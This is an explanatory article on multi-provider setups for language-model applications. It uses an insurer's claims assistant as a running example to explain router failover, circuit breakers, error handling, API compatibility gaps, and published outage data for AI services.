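# Using several AI providers: protection against outages and protection against wrong or harmful answers

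## Two kinds of failure and two kinds of diversity

Many organizations build software on language models that other companies run. Because these services sometimes stop responding, some organizations sign up with two or more companies and use a router, a piece of software that selects which company's model gets each request. When the first choice returns an error or takes too long, the router sends the request to a backup. Engineers call this failover. It protects against missing responses, but a good record on outages doesn't show whether a second company's model also protects against wrong or harmful responses.

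### The claims assistant

Suppose an insurer's claims handlers work with an AI assistant. A handler pastes in a customer's claim and the policy text, and the assistant uses model A to draft an answer on whether the policy pays. The insurer also has a contract with another company for model B, and a router switches to B when A fails.

On Monday, every request to A returns an error. The router sends each one to B, the backup the insurer bought for such outages. B drafts the answers, and the handlers notice at most a change of tone.

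On Tuesday, A is working again. A customer claims for a kitchen floor that a burst pipe ruined overnight. The policy covers sudden escapes of water but excludes damage from gradual leaks. Within two seconds, A returns a correctly formatted draft that refuses the claim under the exclusion, even though a pipe that bursts overnight is clearly not a gradual leak. Because the response is valid and on time, the router passes it to the handler and never sends the request to B. Contracts with ten more companies would not have changed the outcome.

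Failover does not provide either of the two things needed for B to have helped Tuesday's customer. A person or some software had to doubt A's draft or send the claim to B regardless, and B had to read correctly the clause that A misread.

The setup is ordinary. Salesforce describes a similar one for Agentforce, its product for building AI agents, in which a secondary provider serves a model request that fails with a server-side error.

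### Names for the parts and the failures

A model is the trained system that turns a request into a response. A provider is a company that serves a model over the internet, and it does not have to be the company that made the model. An endpoint is one model served by one provider at one network address. The insurer has two endpoints, model A from one provider and model B from another. It would also have two endpoints if it bought model A from two providers.

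Routers treat these cases differently. OpenRouter, a commercial router, lets customers list several models in order of preference, according to its *Model Fallbacks* documentation. By default, it tries the providers of the preferred model before it moves to another model, so a customer may get the same model from a backup provider or a different model.

Availability is the share of time, or of requests, for which a service returns any response. A's availability was very low on Monday and perfect on Tuesday. Tuesday's problem was a silent failure, which is a response that arrives normally and in valid form but is wrong or harmful.

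Computer scientists made much the same distinction long before language models. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) separates content failures, where the information delivered is wrong, from timing failures and from halts, where the service stops. It also separates signaled failures, which come with a warning, from unsignaled ones. Monday's failure was a signaled halt, and Tuesday's was an unsignaled content failure.

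Avižienis and colleagues use two terms in different senses from ours. For them, a "silent failure" is the absence of any output, and "availability" means readiness for *correct* service. They define an outage as any period of incorrect service, so by their definition the insurer had an outage on Tuesday as well. There is a good case for that stricter usage, but the narrower sense of availability fits what routers measure. OpenRouter's *Uptime Optimization* lists response times, error rates and availability as the signals that guide its routing, but not correctness.

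Failover perfectly suits what the same taxonomy calls a fail-stop system, one whose failures are, to an acceptable extent, only halts. If A could fail only by stopping, B would cover every failure of A as long as B was up. But language models can keep responding while they get things wrong, and it may take judgment to establish that an answer is wrong. Avižienis and colleagues allow for this too, noting that failures can be disputable and that people may recognize one only afterwards, through its consequences. The insurer may learn about Tuesday's failure when the customer appeals, or may never learn about it if the customer gives up.

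### Overlap in time and overlap in inputs

Endpoints have availability diversity when they are unlikely to be down at the same time. Models have behavioral diversity when they are unlikely to give wrong or harmful answers to the same inputs.

Both definitions count failures that two providers share, but they count different failures. Availability diversity depends on how many hours both endpoints were down at the same time, and behavioral diversity depends on how many claims both models got wrong. Outage records contain no information about which claims the models got wrong.

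Suppose, with invented numbers, that A and B each misread 10 claims in every 1,000. If they misread different claims, at least one model is right about every claim, and a handler who saw both drafts would find them in conflict on 20 of the 1,000. If they misread the same 10, neither model is right about those claims, and the handler would see a conflict only where the two drafts were wrong in different ways. Each model's accuracy is the same in both cases, so the insurer can't learn which case it is in by testing the models one at a time.

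If A's errors had nothing to do with B's, both would misread a given claim with probability 0.01 × 0.01, or about once in 10,000 claims. If the insurer finds that both misread 5 in every 1,000, that is fifty times the rate expected by chance, and the errors are correlated. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) uses this comparison with chance to score the behavioral diversity of programs written by language models. A score of zero means that failures overlap as much as they would if they were independent, a positive score means they overlap more, and a negative score means they overlap less.

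### Doing the same job and responding differently

Ecologists have long studied why a backup helps with one kind of failure and not another, and their answer applies well to AI providers. An ecosystem has functional redundancy when several of its species fill similar roles, so that one can replace another. *Functional redundancy*, a glossary entry from IPBES, the intergovernmental platform on biodiversity, describes this as a sort of insurance.

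Having several species that contribute to the same function protects an ecosystem only if those species react differently to a change in their environment. Elmqvist, Folke and colleagues (2003), in *Response diversity, ecosystem change, and resilience*, call this response diversity. On a coral reef, for example, small territorial fish and sea urchins keep algae in check by grazing, and so do schools of larger fish that roam over a much wider area. When a local storm kills the animals that cannot move away, the roaming schools carry on grazing, as Walker, Crépin and colleagues (2023) describe in *Response diversity as a sustainability strategy*. If all the grazers had been territorial, the reef could have had just as many of them before the storm and hardly any after it. Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Diversity is essential for resilience to thrive* says that a system needs backups and that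 they should respond differently to shocks.

Response diversity is easy to confuse with functional diversity, the variety of jobs that the parts do. Kunze (2026), in *Species Interactions Determine the Importance of Response Diversity for Community*, distinguishes them using two kinds of trait. Effect traits, such as how fast a species takes up resources, influence what it does for the ecosystem. Response traits, such as the highest temperature it can tolerate, influence how it fares when conditions change. A good backup has effect traits similar to those of the part it replaces, but different response traits.

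Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, apply this distinction to language models. Functional diversity widens what a system of several models can do. For example, a model that transcribes phone calls would extend the insurer's assistant, but it could not back up A because it does not read policies. Response diversity allows redundancy to absorb a failure. Their central claim is that model diversity should be defined relative to the property it is supposed to protect.

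So the insurer should first specify which disturbance it wants protection against. If A's provider has a breakdown, A stops and B continues, and this difference in response makes the redundancy real. If A misreads an awkwardly worded exclusion clause, B may misread it too, and the fact that B kept working during the breakdown doesn't show whether it will. The same two models may therefore be an excellent pair against a breakdown and useless against the clause.

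Walker and colleagues illustrate the general point with the Suez Canal, which the container ship Ever Given blocked for six days in 2021. A wider canal would make traffic more resilient to a ship running aground, but not to an armed conflict that closed the route.

The fact that two models come from different companies is at best weak evidence of behavioral diversity. Different people built model B, perhaps with different data and methods, so it will sometimes make different mistakes from model A. But Tieman and Markou warn that an organizational label need not imply independent behavior, and they measured how often pairs of models fail together. Even a model B that made none of A's mistakes would not have helped on Tuesday, because it received no request.

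### Four arrangements

The insurer could arrange its backup in several ways. In the table, an outage means a request to the first endpoint gets no usable response, and a bad answer means a silent failure like Tuesday's.

| Arrangement | Against an outage | Against a bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| Same model at two providers | Covers the loss of either provider. Offers nothing if one cause takes down both. | Offers almost nothing. Both endpoints run the same model and will tend to misread the same clause. |
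| Two models at one provider | Covers trouble that stays with one model, such as a shortage of capacity for it. Offers nothing when the whole provider goes down. | Can help if the models err on different inputs and something compares or checks their answers. Failover alone offers nothing. |
| Two models at two providers | Covers the loss of either provider and trouble with either model. Offers nothing if one cause takes down both providers. | Can help if the models err on different inputs and something compares or checks their answers. Failover alone offers nothing. |
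| Two models at two companies that rent the same data center | Covers a fault inside one company's own software. Offers nothing if the data center loses power or its network connection. | Can help if the models err on different inputs and something compares or checks their answers. The shared building makes no difference to this. |

Buying the same model from two providers gives the insurer availability diversity but almost no behavioral diversity. The two endpoints may differ slightly, because providers can run a model at different levels of numerical precision, and lower precision can change some answers. OpenRouter lets customers filter providers by this precision, called the quantization level. But the insurer has no reason to expect the changes to occur on the claims the model gets wrong, so it should not count them as protection.

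A single cloud company may serve models from two rival developers. If the insurer uses both models, it has as much behavioral diversity as it would get by buying them from separate sellers, but it still loses both if the cloud company goes down. An organization that counts vendors mixes up availability, which depends on who serves the models and on what equipment, with behavior, which depends mostly on who trained them and how.

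The shared data center is a different problem, because the insurer appears to have diversified by contracting with two companies for two models, yet an outage at the data center would stop both. Walker and colleagues describe the same problem in small fisheries. Households that fear a poor catch may start selling and repairing fishing gear, but those trades also depend on abundant fish, so a collapse of the stock hurts them all. They call this false response diversity.

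In dependable computing, the loss of power there is called a common cause, meaning one event that makes several components fail together. Insurers face the same problem, because insurance works best when customers' losses are uncorrelated and struggles when almost everyone suffers damage at once.

A common cause can also produce bad answers, and the most likely source may be the insurer itself. The insurer writes one set of instructions for the assistant and sends the same policy text to whichever model is in use. If somebody has uploaded last year's wording, A and B may both apply an exclusion that no longer exists, even if their makers trained them very differently. Tieman and Markou therefore argue for comparing AI agents as complete configurations, including the instructions, memory and tools around the model, rather than comparing the models alone.

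## How a router moves a request from one provider to another

The router switched the insurer to model B on Monday using only where the request could go, how long the reply took and which status code came back with it, none of which required any information about insurance.

### One request, step by step

The insurer's application first writes the request in a format the router accepts. The request names the preferred model and contains a list of messages, here the insurer's standing instructions followed by the policy text and the claim. It may also contain settings, such as a maximum length for the answer, and descriptions of tools. A tool is a function in the insurer's software, such as one that looks up a customer's past claims, that the application can run when the model's output calls for it.

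Next, the router picks an endpoint. The insurer could tell it to try A and then B, but routers usually spread the load when several endpoints serve the same model. LiteLLM's *Router*, the documentation for open-source routing software, describes a default that picks at random but favors endpoints with higher rate limits, which are caps on how much a customer may send per minute. An operator can instead have the router choose the fastest endpoint, the cheapest, or the one with the fewest calls in progress. OpenRouter's *Provider Routing* describes a blend of price, speed and reliability, measured from recent traffic. Most requests go to providers that come close to the best on this blend. An earlier OpenRouter rule moved providers with significant outages in the last 30 seconds to the end of the list and weighted the rest by the inverse square of their price, so a provider charging $1 was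 nine times as likely to get the request as one charging $3.

If the chosen endpoint expects a different format, the router translates the request. *Anthropic*, a guide to another router, Bifrost, describes how Bifrost converts requests from OpenAI's format to the one used by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. It moves the standing instructions from the message list to a separate field, merges consecutive tool results into one message and renames several settings. In tool descriptions, it renames the field that lists a function's inputs and drops the `strict` setting, which is supposed to guarantee that the model's tool calls fit that list.

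The router then sends the request and starts a timer. In LiteLLM, a time limit set on the request overrides one set for the endpoint, which overrides the general default.

The reply includes a status code, a three-digit number that reports the result of a request. A 200 means the request succeeded, so the router translates the reply back into the application's format and returns it. Codes in the 400s usually indicate a problem with the request, and codes in the 500s a problem with the server. After an error, the router may try the same endpoint again or move to the next one.

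The insurer can find out afterwards which model wrote a draft, because OpenRouter includes the model's name in the response. LiteLLM adds the number of backups it tried. Both are worth logging, since the handler may have no other way to tell that B wrote the draft.

### The algorithm

The simplified procedure below is based on LiteLLM's settings. The list of endpoints is in order of preference, and a call that exceeds the time limit counts as an error.

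```
function send(request, endpoints):
    last_error = "no endpoint available"
    for endpoint in endpoints:
        if endpoint is resting: skip to the next endpoint
        for attempt in 1 .. (1 + max_retries):
            reply = call(endpoint, translate(request), time_limit)
            if reply.status == 200:
                return translate_back(reply)
            if reply.error is "malformed request":
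                return reply.error
            last_error = reply.error
            record a failure for endpoint
            if failures in the last minute > allowed_failures:
                rest endpoint for cooldown seconds
                leave the inner loop
            if reply.error is "rate limit" and attempts remain:
                wait, doubling the wait each time
    return last_error
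```

The inner loop retries the same endpoint, because many faults last only a moment. LiteLLM retries most errors immediately, but after a rate-limit error it waits longer each time, since an immediate retry would probably hit the same limit. The outer loop, the failover, goes through the list of endpoints once. If every endpoint fails, the application receives the last error.

A long time limit can delay the switch to another provider. Suppose A accepts connections but never replies, and the insurer has set a limit of 30 seconds per attempt and allowed two retries. A handler then waits 90 seconds before B receives the request. LiteLLM's *reliable completions*, which covers a simpler feature without the full router, warns that its backup list has no limit on total time, so each slow endpoint adds to the wait.

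### The circuit breaker

Without the resting rule, every handler on Monday would have gone through those 90 seconds. Under this rule, known as a circuit breaker, the router stops calling an endpoint for a while after repeated errors and sends new requests straight to the backup. LiteLLM calls this a cooldown.

The operator has to choose how many failures to allow and how long to pause requests to the endpoint afterward. LiteLLM's documentation gives a default pause of 60 seconds in its text and 1 second in its code listing, so it is safer to set the number explicitly. Salesforce's *When LLMs Go Down, Ensure Your Agents Stay Up* describes the circuit breaker the company uses. If at least 40% of requests to OpenAI fail within a 60-second window, the breaker moves all traffic to the same model on Microsoft's Azure cloud, and it resets after 20 minutes if OpenAI has recovered. Salesforce uses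 the breaker partly to avoid switching back and forth while a provider is half recovered.

A breaker that counts failures behaves differently from one that measures the percentage of requests that fail. At 1,000 requests a minute, a nearly healthy endpoint that fails 1% of the time produces ten failures a minute. That would trip a breaker with a limit of three failures, but would not trip one set at 40%. At five requests a minute, two failures by chance are enough to reach 40%.

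An oversensitive breaker can also cause an outage. If every endpoint for a model is resting, LiteLLM returns an error that none is available, although some of them might have answered. Routers therefore need a way to detect when an endpoint has recovered. The simplest is to try it with the next real request after its rest period expires. LiteLLM's *health check routing* describes an alternative in which the router sends test requests in the background, every 30 seconds in its example. OpenRouter keeps sending a small share of traffic to providers that have fallen well behind, but cuts off those whose errors are far worse than the others'.

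Salesforce also has a method for calls that are slow but haven't failed. If the first call takes too long, its software starts a second one in parallel. It uses whichever reply arrives first, without comparing the quality of the two, and cancels the other call.

### What triggers failover

Providers word their errors differently, so OpenRouter maps them to one common set of types. LiteLLM does the same for some of the main ones. The status codes in the table follow Triton AI's *Errors and retries*, the documentation for a gateway at the University of California San Diego.

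| What the router sees | What it usually means | What routers usually do |
|---|---|---|
| 429 | The customer has reached a rate limit, or the provider is out of capacity | Wait and retry, or go to the next endpoint |
| 500 to 504 | The provider's servers failed | Retry a few times, then go to the next endpoint |
| No reply within the time limit, or a dropped connection | Overload or a network fault | Retry, or go to the next endpoint |
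| An error about length | The request exceeds the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in | Try a model with a larger window, if the operator has listed one |
| A moderation error | A content filter blocked the request | Try another model, if the operator has allowed it |
| 400 or 422 | The request is malformed | Return the error to the application |
| 401 or 403 | The access key is invalid or lacks permission | Routers differ |

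The sources disagree on the last row. LLM Gateway's *How We Handle LLM Provider Failover at Scale* treats an invalid key as the customer's mistake and doesn't retry the request with another provider, whereas Salesforce fails over on 401, 403 and 404 errors. If the insurer's key for A expires overnight, the Salesforce approach keeps the handlers working, because B has a separate key. But the insurer could run on its backup for weeks unless someone watches the logs.

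The handling of malformed requests is less certain than the table suggests. According to OpenRouter's documentation on model fallbacks, any error can trigger a switch to another model by default, but according to its article on reliability, a malformed request goes straight back to the customer. An organization that depends on either behavior should test it.

### When a response breaks off midway

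Many applications stream the answer, showing it piece by piece while the model is still generating it. If an error occurs before the first piece, the router gets an ordinary status code and can still switch to another provider. Once text has reached the handler's screen, the router can't take it back. If an error occurs after that, LLM Gateway passes it on to the application instead of trying another provider.

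Kindo's *Responses API errors* explains that the status code stays at 200 when a stream fails midway. The server has already sent the code by then. According to OpenRouter's *errors and debugging*, the error arrives inside the stream as an event whose `finish_reason`, the field that records why the model stopped writing, is "error". An application that checks only the status code would log the failed request as a success.

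Suppose A's draft breaks off after "We will pay for the damage to your kitchen floor", and the missing half is "up to a limit of $2,000". If the application ignores the `finish_reason`, the handler gets a grammatical sentence that promises too much. It is safest to discard the fragment and send the whole request to B. Asking B to finish A's sentence would save a few seconds, but B might have reached a different decision on the claim.

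An answer can also stop because it reached the maximum length the application set. The response then has a status of 200 and a `finish_reason` of "length". The router treats this as a normal response, so the application has to check for this case as well.

Abandoning a request does not always stop the provider from generating a response and charging for it. OpenRouter lists Bedrock, Groq, Google and Mistral among the providers that continue to do both after a customer closes the stream.

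### When a tool call has already acted

Repeating a failed request for text is harmless apart from the cost, but repeating an action may not be. With an ordinary tool, the model only returns the name of a function and its inputs. The application runs the function and sends the result back in a new request.

Suppose the assistant can issue payments. A requests a $2,000 payment to a customer, the application makes it, and A goes down before it can process the result. The router sends the next request to B. If that request includes both A's tool call and the result, it shows that the customer has been paid, and B can continue from there. If the application restarts the task from the beginning, B may well request the same payment again.

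A timeout creates the same uncertainty between the application and the payment system, because the payment may have gone through even though no reply arrived in time. If the application never learns the result, the history it sends to B contains a tool call with no result, which some providers reject. LiteLLM's *Message Sanitization for Tool Calling for anthropic models* describes an optional feature that repairs the history so that the provider accepts it, but the repair can't show whether the payment went through.

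The standard protection against duplicate payments is outside the router. The application gives each intended payment a unique identifier, called an idempotency key, and the payment system does not carry out two payments with the same key. The key must be tied to the claim, not to the model's request, because B's request for the payment will look like a new one. Tools that run on the provider's side need extra care because the provider may run them while still producing its response, so a router that retries the request could repeat the action before the application has seen anything.

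### How OpenAI's format became the common interface

Routers can switch providers this easily because many providers accept requests in roughly the same format. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, introduced the format for its own customers, and many developers wrote software around it. Competitors that accepted the same requests could then win those developers without asking them to rewrite their programs. For example, Google Cloud's *Using OpenAI libraries with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* states that customers can compare OpenAI's models with those on Google's platform without changing their existing code.

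An interface that accepts this format is called an OpenAI-compatible API. Google's *OpenAI compatibility* lists only three lines to change when switching: the access key, the web address and the model name. Google still labels its support beta. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, Anthropic offers its own version mainly so that developers can test its models, and it directs them to its native interface for several features.

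The most widely copied version is called Chat Completions, and it standardizes three main things:

- **Messages.** Each one has a role and some content. The role shows whether the text is a standing instruction, a user's input, an earlier answer from the model or the result of a tool.
- **Tool descriptions.** Each tool has a name, a description in plain language and a structured list of its inputs.
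- **Output.** The answer, any tool calls, the reason the model stopped and the number of tokens (the chunks of text that providers bill for) all have fixed places.

This lets an application send the insurer's claim to either model and find the draft in the same field of the reply, but the two models may still receive different instructions.

### What the common format leaves open

The table compares how the compatible interfaces of Anthropic and Google Cloud treat some of OpenAI's settings.

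| Setting | Purpose in OpenAI's format | Anthropic | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| `seed` | Makes answers more repeatable | Ignores it | Uses Gemini's own seed setting |
| `frequency_penalty` | Discourages repetition | Ignores it | Supports it |
| `reasoning_effort` | Sets how much the model reasons before it answers | Ignores it | Converts it to a token budget, such as 8,192 for "medium" |
| `strict`, for tools | Makes tool calls fit the description | Ignores it | Does not list it as supported |
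| `temperature` | Controls how random the wording is | Lowers values above 1 to 1; on Claude 4.7 and later models, rejects values below 1 | Supports it |
| `response_format` set to `json_object` | Requires the answer in JSON, a structured text format | Rejects the request | Supports it |
| `tool_choice` set to `required` | Forces the model to call a tool | Rejects the request on some recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 | Supports it |

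A setting that the backup provider rejects can make the backup fail, but one test request with that setting is enough to find the problem beforehand. Suppose the insurer has set the temperature to 0 to keep the drafts consistent, and model B is a recent Claude model. Everything works while A is up. When A fails, B's endpoint returns an error for every request unless the router removes the setting first.

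Ignored settings are harder to notice because the response looks normal. If the insurer relies on `strict` to keep the payment tool's inputs valid, it loses that guarantee when the router switches to Claude through the compatible interface, and the reply contains no warning. Google Cloud also ignores any parameter it doesn't support. Anthropic has made at least one of these gaps visible. In 2025, Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility (beta)* stated that the interface would remove audio input and process the rest of the request, so a claim with a recorded phone call would have produced an answer based on the text alone. The interface now returns an error instead.

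Some fields survive but change their meaning. OpenAI's format allows standing instructions anywhere in a conversation, whereas Anthropic's compatible interface moves them all to the start. If the insurer's application adds "the next claim falls under the business policy" halfway through, that instruction ends up ahead of every message, and B has no way to identify which claim is the next one. Google Cloud uses the OpenAPI specification for a tool's list of inputs, whereas OpenAI uses JSON Schema, and the two differ in some keywords. The lowest setting for `reasoning_effort`, "minimal", becomes "low" on Gemini 4 Argon, so the same setting can produce a different amount of reasoning.

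A router that uses a provider's native interface avoids some of these gaps, but what gets through then depends on the router's own translation. Bifrost drops `strict` too. By default, OpenRouter may send a request to a provider that doesn't support all the request's settings, and the provider ignores the ones it doesn't know. OpenRouter does prefer providers that support a few important features, including tools and output formats. Customers can set `require_parameters` to exclude every provider that would ignore a setting. I expect many leave it off, since it leaves fewer backups.

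### The draft standard

A proposal for AI routing has appeared among the working documents of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. The proposal, *Multi-Provider Extensions for Agentic AI Inference APIs* (Chen, Jalil and Cocker, 2026), treats OpenAI's newer format, the Responses API, as a de facto standard and adds optional fields for routing. An application could request automatic failover, manual failover or none, and the router's reply would name the provider that answered.

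The March 2026 revision of the proposal was a draft, not a standard. Its intended status was "informational", and it was valid only until 15 September 2026. Its sample requests also show how loose the common interface still is. They go to the Responses API but put the text in a field called `messages`, as Chat Completions does. In the Responses API that field is `input`, as LiteLLM's *v1/messages → /responses Parameter Mapping* shows.

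One of the proposed fields sets a minimum quality between 0 and 1. Chen and colleagues define it as a threshold for choosing providers, so it would apply before any model answers the claim.

### The signals a router has

Routers differ in what they record, but the signals that LiteLLM and OpenRouter use for routing, together with the fields of an ordinary response, come to roughly this list:

- the status code and the type of any error
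- the time until the first piece of the answer, the total time and the speed of the output
- each endpoint's recent rate of errors and rate-limit rejections
- the number of calls in progress and the usage in the current minute
- the price
- the length of the request, the model's context window and the settings that each provider supports
- the reason the model stopped and the number of tokens it used
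- whether tool calls are well formed

OpenRouter lists the last of these under "quality", but it concerns only form, and a well-formed tool call can still pay the wrong customer.

None of these default signals measures whether the answer is correct, so Tuesday's wrong refusal produced the same readings as a correct draft would have. OpenRouter tells its customers that a garbage answer with a status of 200 never triggers a fallback, and that they should validate responses themselves when correctness matters.

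## How much downtime a second provider removes

On Monday, B took over from A because B was up and the switch worked. Over a year, the downtime B removes depends on how many hours A is down, how many of those hours B is down too, and how often the switch fails. The insurer can roughly estimate the first two from what providers publish about their outages, but it can learn how often its switch fails only by testing it.

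### Two outages at OpenAI

On December 11, 2024, all of OpenAI's services worked badly or not at all from 3:16 to 7:38 p.m. Pacific time. According to OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (2024), the cause was a change meant to improve reliability.

OpenAI runs its models on hundreds of clusters, which are groups of servers that work as one system. Each cluster has a control plane, which manages the servers, and a data plane, which handles customers' requests. Engineers installed a new telemetry service to collect measurements from the control planes. Its configuration made every server in a cluster send resource-intensive queries to the control plane, and the queries took more resources in larger clusters. Thousands of servers sent these queries at once, and the control planes of most large clusters went down.

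The data plane can run largely without the control plane, but its programs find each other through a directory, DNS, that depended on the control plane. Each server kept a temporary copy of the directory, so for about 20 minutes little seemed wrong and the rollout continued. When the copies expired, the programs could no longer find each other and requests failed. A trial on a test cluster had shown no problem because the effect appeared only above a certain cluster size.

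The engineers identified the cause at 3:16, the same minute customers began to notice. But they could remove the telemetry service only through the control planes it had overloaded. They shrank clusters, blocked new queries and added servers to the control planes until they regained access. The API was mostly working by 5:36 and fully working at 7:38.

The outage of June 9–10, 2025 lasted longer but was only partial. According to OpenAI, a routine operating-system update restarted a network service on many of the GPU servers that run its models. The restart conflicted with a networking program OpenAI had installed and deleted the servers' network routes, which disconnected them. OpenAI had no emergency tool for restoring the connections, so it had to reinstall the system on the affected servers. API availability fell to 75%, and the API recovered fully at 12:30 p.m., almost 13 hours after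 the trouble began.

Neither fault could spread to a rival's endpoint. The telemetry service ran on OpenAI's clusters, and the update conflicted with OpenAI's own networking program. A rival with the same operating system and update schedule would not have had that program. Another company serving the same OpenAI model from its own clusters would also have escaped both faults, because nothing was wrong with the model. Rivals do sometimes fail together, but that takes a different kind of cause or a coincidence. The OECD's *Simultaneous Outages Hit Major AI Chatbots Globally* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok failed together on September 3, 2026.

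The insurer's router would have had to handle the two outages differently. At the worst point in December, retrying A was probably useless. In June, about three requests in four succeeded even at the worst point. If each attempt had independently had a 25% chance of failing, a request with two retries would have failed only 1.6% of the time. A circuit breaker with Salesforce's 40% threshold would have stayed closed throughout, letting requests through to A, so the router would have had to send the remaining failures to B one by one.

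### Causes that stay inside one company

Companies tend to explain their worst outages publicly and say little about the rest. Two studies by Microsoft researchers use internal records instead.

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, classified the causes of severe incidents at Microsoft between June 2020 and February 2024:

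| Cause | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| Infrastructure, such as worn-out GPUs or network faults | 27.2% |
| Configuration, such as too few copies of a model | 24.5% |
| Bugs in the code | 21.5% |
| The way customers used the service | 14.1% |
| Operators' mistakes, such as expired credentials | 12.7% |

About 86% of these incidents began on Microsoft's side, and a provider with its own servers and staff would not have shared them. But Microsoft also rents out data centers, so some of the infrastructure faults could have affected other AI providers that rented from it. Failover is less suited to incidents that began with customers. If the insurer's own software overloads A with requests, the router may pass the overload on to B.

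In 14.5% of the incidents, the main symptom was a silent failure, such as poor content or a malfunctioning content filter, so failover would not have helped.

The more recent study, *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025), examined all 156 high-severity incidents from April to June 2025 on a Microsoft platform for running models. In 94 of them, the fault was in the inference engine, the program that loads a model and produces its answers. Most of those 94 were timeouts or exhausted resources. At least 135 of the 156 incidents produced a status code, mainly 500, that usually causes routers to fail over.

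A quarter of April's incidents took more than about 32 hours to mitigate, and a quarter of May's took more than about 49 hours. Microsoft's engineers fixed only seven of the 156 incidents by rerouting traffic, but that number understates how often rerouting could have helped a customer. In 75 cases the engineers took no action beyond monitoring, often because the problem passed by itself, and a customer with a backup could have used it in the meantime.

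### How often the services failed up to 2024

*An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services* (Chu, Talluri and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed public comparison of providers, but its data end in August 2024 and are now dated. It covers everything that OpenAI, Anthropic and Character.AI had published on their status pages about eight services, starting in February 2021 for OpenAI and in 2023 for the other two companies. The table shows the four services closest to the insurer's needs.

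| Service | Median time between incidents | Median time to resolve | Days without an outage | Average availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | 1.99 days | 1.23 hours | 92.7% | 99.82% |
| ChatGPT | 2.04 days | 1.32 hours | 88.9% | 99.66% |
| Anthropic API | 2.09 days | 0.77 hours | 94.0% | 99.92% |
| Claude (chatbot) | 1.74 days | 0.93 hours | 93.1% | 99.84% |

An incident here is any problem the company reported, and many incidents were too small to count as outages. So a service could have an incident every two days and still have no outage on more than 90% of days.

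The OpenAI API had a median of two days between incidents but a mean of 5.6 days, because incidents came in bursts with quiet weeks between them. Most incidents ended within three hours, but 6% of OpenAI's and nearly 8% of Anthropic's lasted more than a day. An insurer that judged A by one good month could easily be misled.

The availability column also understates outage time, because it counts a minute of partial outage, which affects a relatively small share of users, as only 0.3 minutes. Chu and colleagues took this formula from industry practice. The Anthropic API had 1,675 minutes of outage in the period, all of it partial, which the formula reduced to 502. Counting every minute in full would lower its availability from 99.92% to about 99.72%. The availability a customer experienced could range from that lower figure, if all their requests failed during those minutes, to 100%, if all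 of them succeeded.

The companies reported all these data themselves. Chu and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that operators can't easily hide failures that many users notice, but did not check whether this holds for AI services.

### Whether rivals failed on the same days

Chu and colleagues counted the days on which two services both had an outage. They found no correlation between outages at different providers and concluded that users could use one provider's service as a backup for another's.

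Their numbers for the two APIs support this. The Anthropic API had outages on 25 days, only one of which was also an outage day for the OpenAI API. Since the OpenAI API had outages on about 7% of all days, chance alone would have produced about two shared days.

The figures for chatbots are less reassuring. ChatGPT had an outage on 7 of the 29 days when the Claude chatbot had one, or 24%, compared with about 11% of all days. Chance would have produced about three shared days. The difference could still be luck, and part of it arises because both companies had more incidents on weekdays than at weekends, so their outages would overlap somewhat even if neither affected the other.

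Counting shared days can also overstate how often both providers are down at once. If A fails at 9 a.m. and recovers before B fails at 4 p.m., the study counts one shared day, even though the insurer's handlers always had a working model.

Companies differ in how often their services fail together. Chu and colleagues found that when one of Anthropic's three services had an outage, each of the others had one on the same day more than 80% of the time, and 72% of Anthropic's incidents affected all three. Only 8% of OpenAI's incidents affected all four of its services. Ranganathan and colleagues found that failures were even more isolated on Microsoft's platform, where 150 of the 156 incidents affected a single endpoint, the address for an individual model. Chu and colleagues counted whole products, which may run on the same models, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable.

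A second model from the same provider can be a useful backup, but how useful depends on how the provider has built its systems, which customers can't easily inspect. A second provider removes much of this uncertainty.

### The record in 2025 and 2026

The most widely quoted recent count of AI disruptions comes from Ookla, whose Downdetector site collects user reports of service problems. Ookla found 6 major disruption days among four AI apps in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026, according to Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026). Claude accounted for 39 of the 51, Gemini for 7, Microsoft Copilot for 3 and ChatGPT for 2.

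These numbers don't show that AI services became eight times less reliable. Ookla counts user reports, and it defines a disruption day as one on which a service received more than ten times its median daily number of reports for January 2025 to mid-April 2026. Claude had almost no reports until mid-July 2025, which lowered its median. As more people used Claude, a moderate problem could generate enough reports to pass the threshold. Claude's outages may well have become more frequent too, but the count can't separate that from user growth. The data also cover apps that people use directly, whereas the insurer uses an API.

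Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI (2026) publish uptime percentages for their APIs on their status pages. The last column below shows how much downtime each percentage would mean if it held for a full year.

| Source and period | Service | Uptime | Downtime per year at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 90 days to June 10, 2026 | Claude API | 99.17% | 73 hours |
| Anthropic, 90 days to August 26, 2026 | Claude API | 99.46% | 47 hours |
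| Anthropic, 90 days to August 26, 2026 | Claude apps on claude.ai | 99.36% | 56 hours |
| OpenAI, December 2025 to March 2026 | OpenAI APIs | 99.99% | 53 minutes |
| OpenAI, December 2025 to March 2026 | ChatGPT | 99.91% | 8 hours |

The table doesn't show that OpenAI's API is fifty times more reliable than Anthropic's, because the two companies' figures cover different periods. OpenAI also warns that its figures are aggregates across all customer tiers, models and types of error. An outage of one model out of many barely changes the average, but a customer who uses only that model loses all service. The table also ends before a series of disruptions at OpenAI. On July 25, 2026, its API, ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex all returned errors at once, which The Next Web (2026) counted as the company's fourth disruption in four days.

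Anthropic's incident log for November 2026 includes both a failure limited to two models and one that affected several products. On November 10, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 returned overload errors for four minutes, and another Claude model would probably have been a sufficient backup. On November 13, a problem that took about two and a half hours to resolve affected the Claude apps, the API and Claude Code together. An outage like this calls for a second provider.

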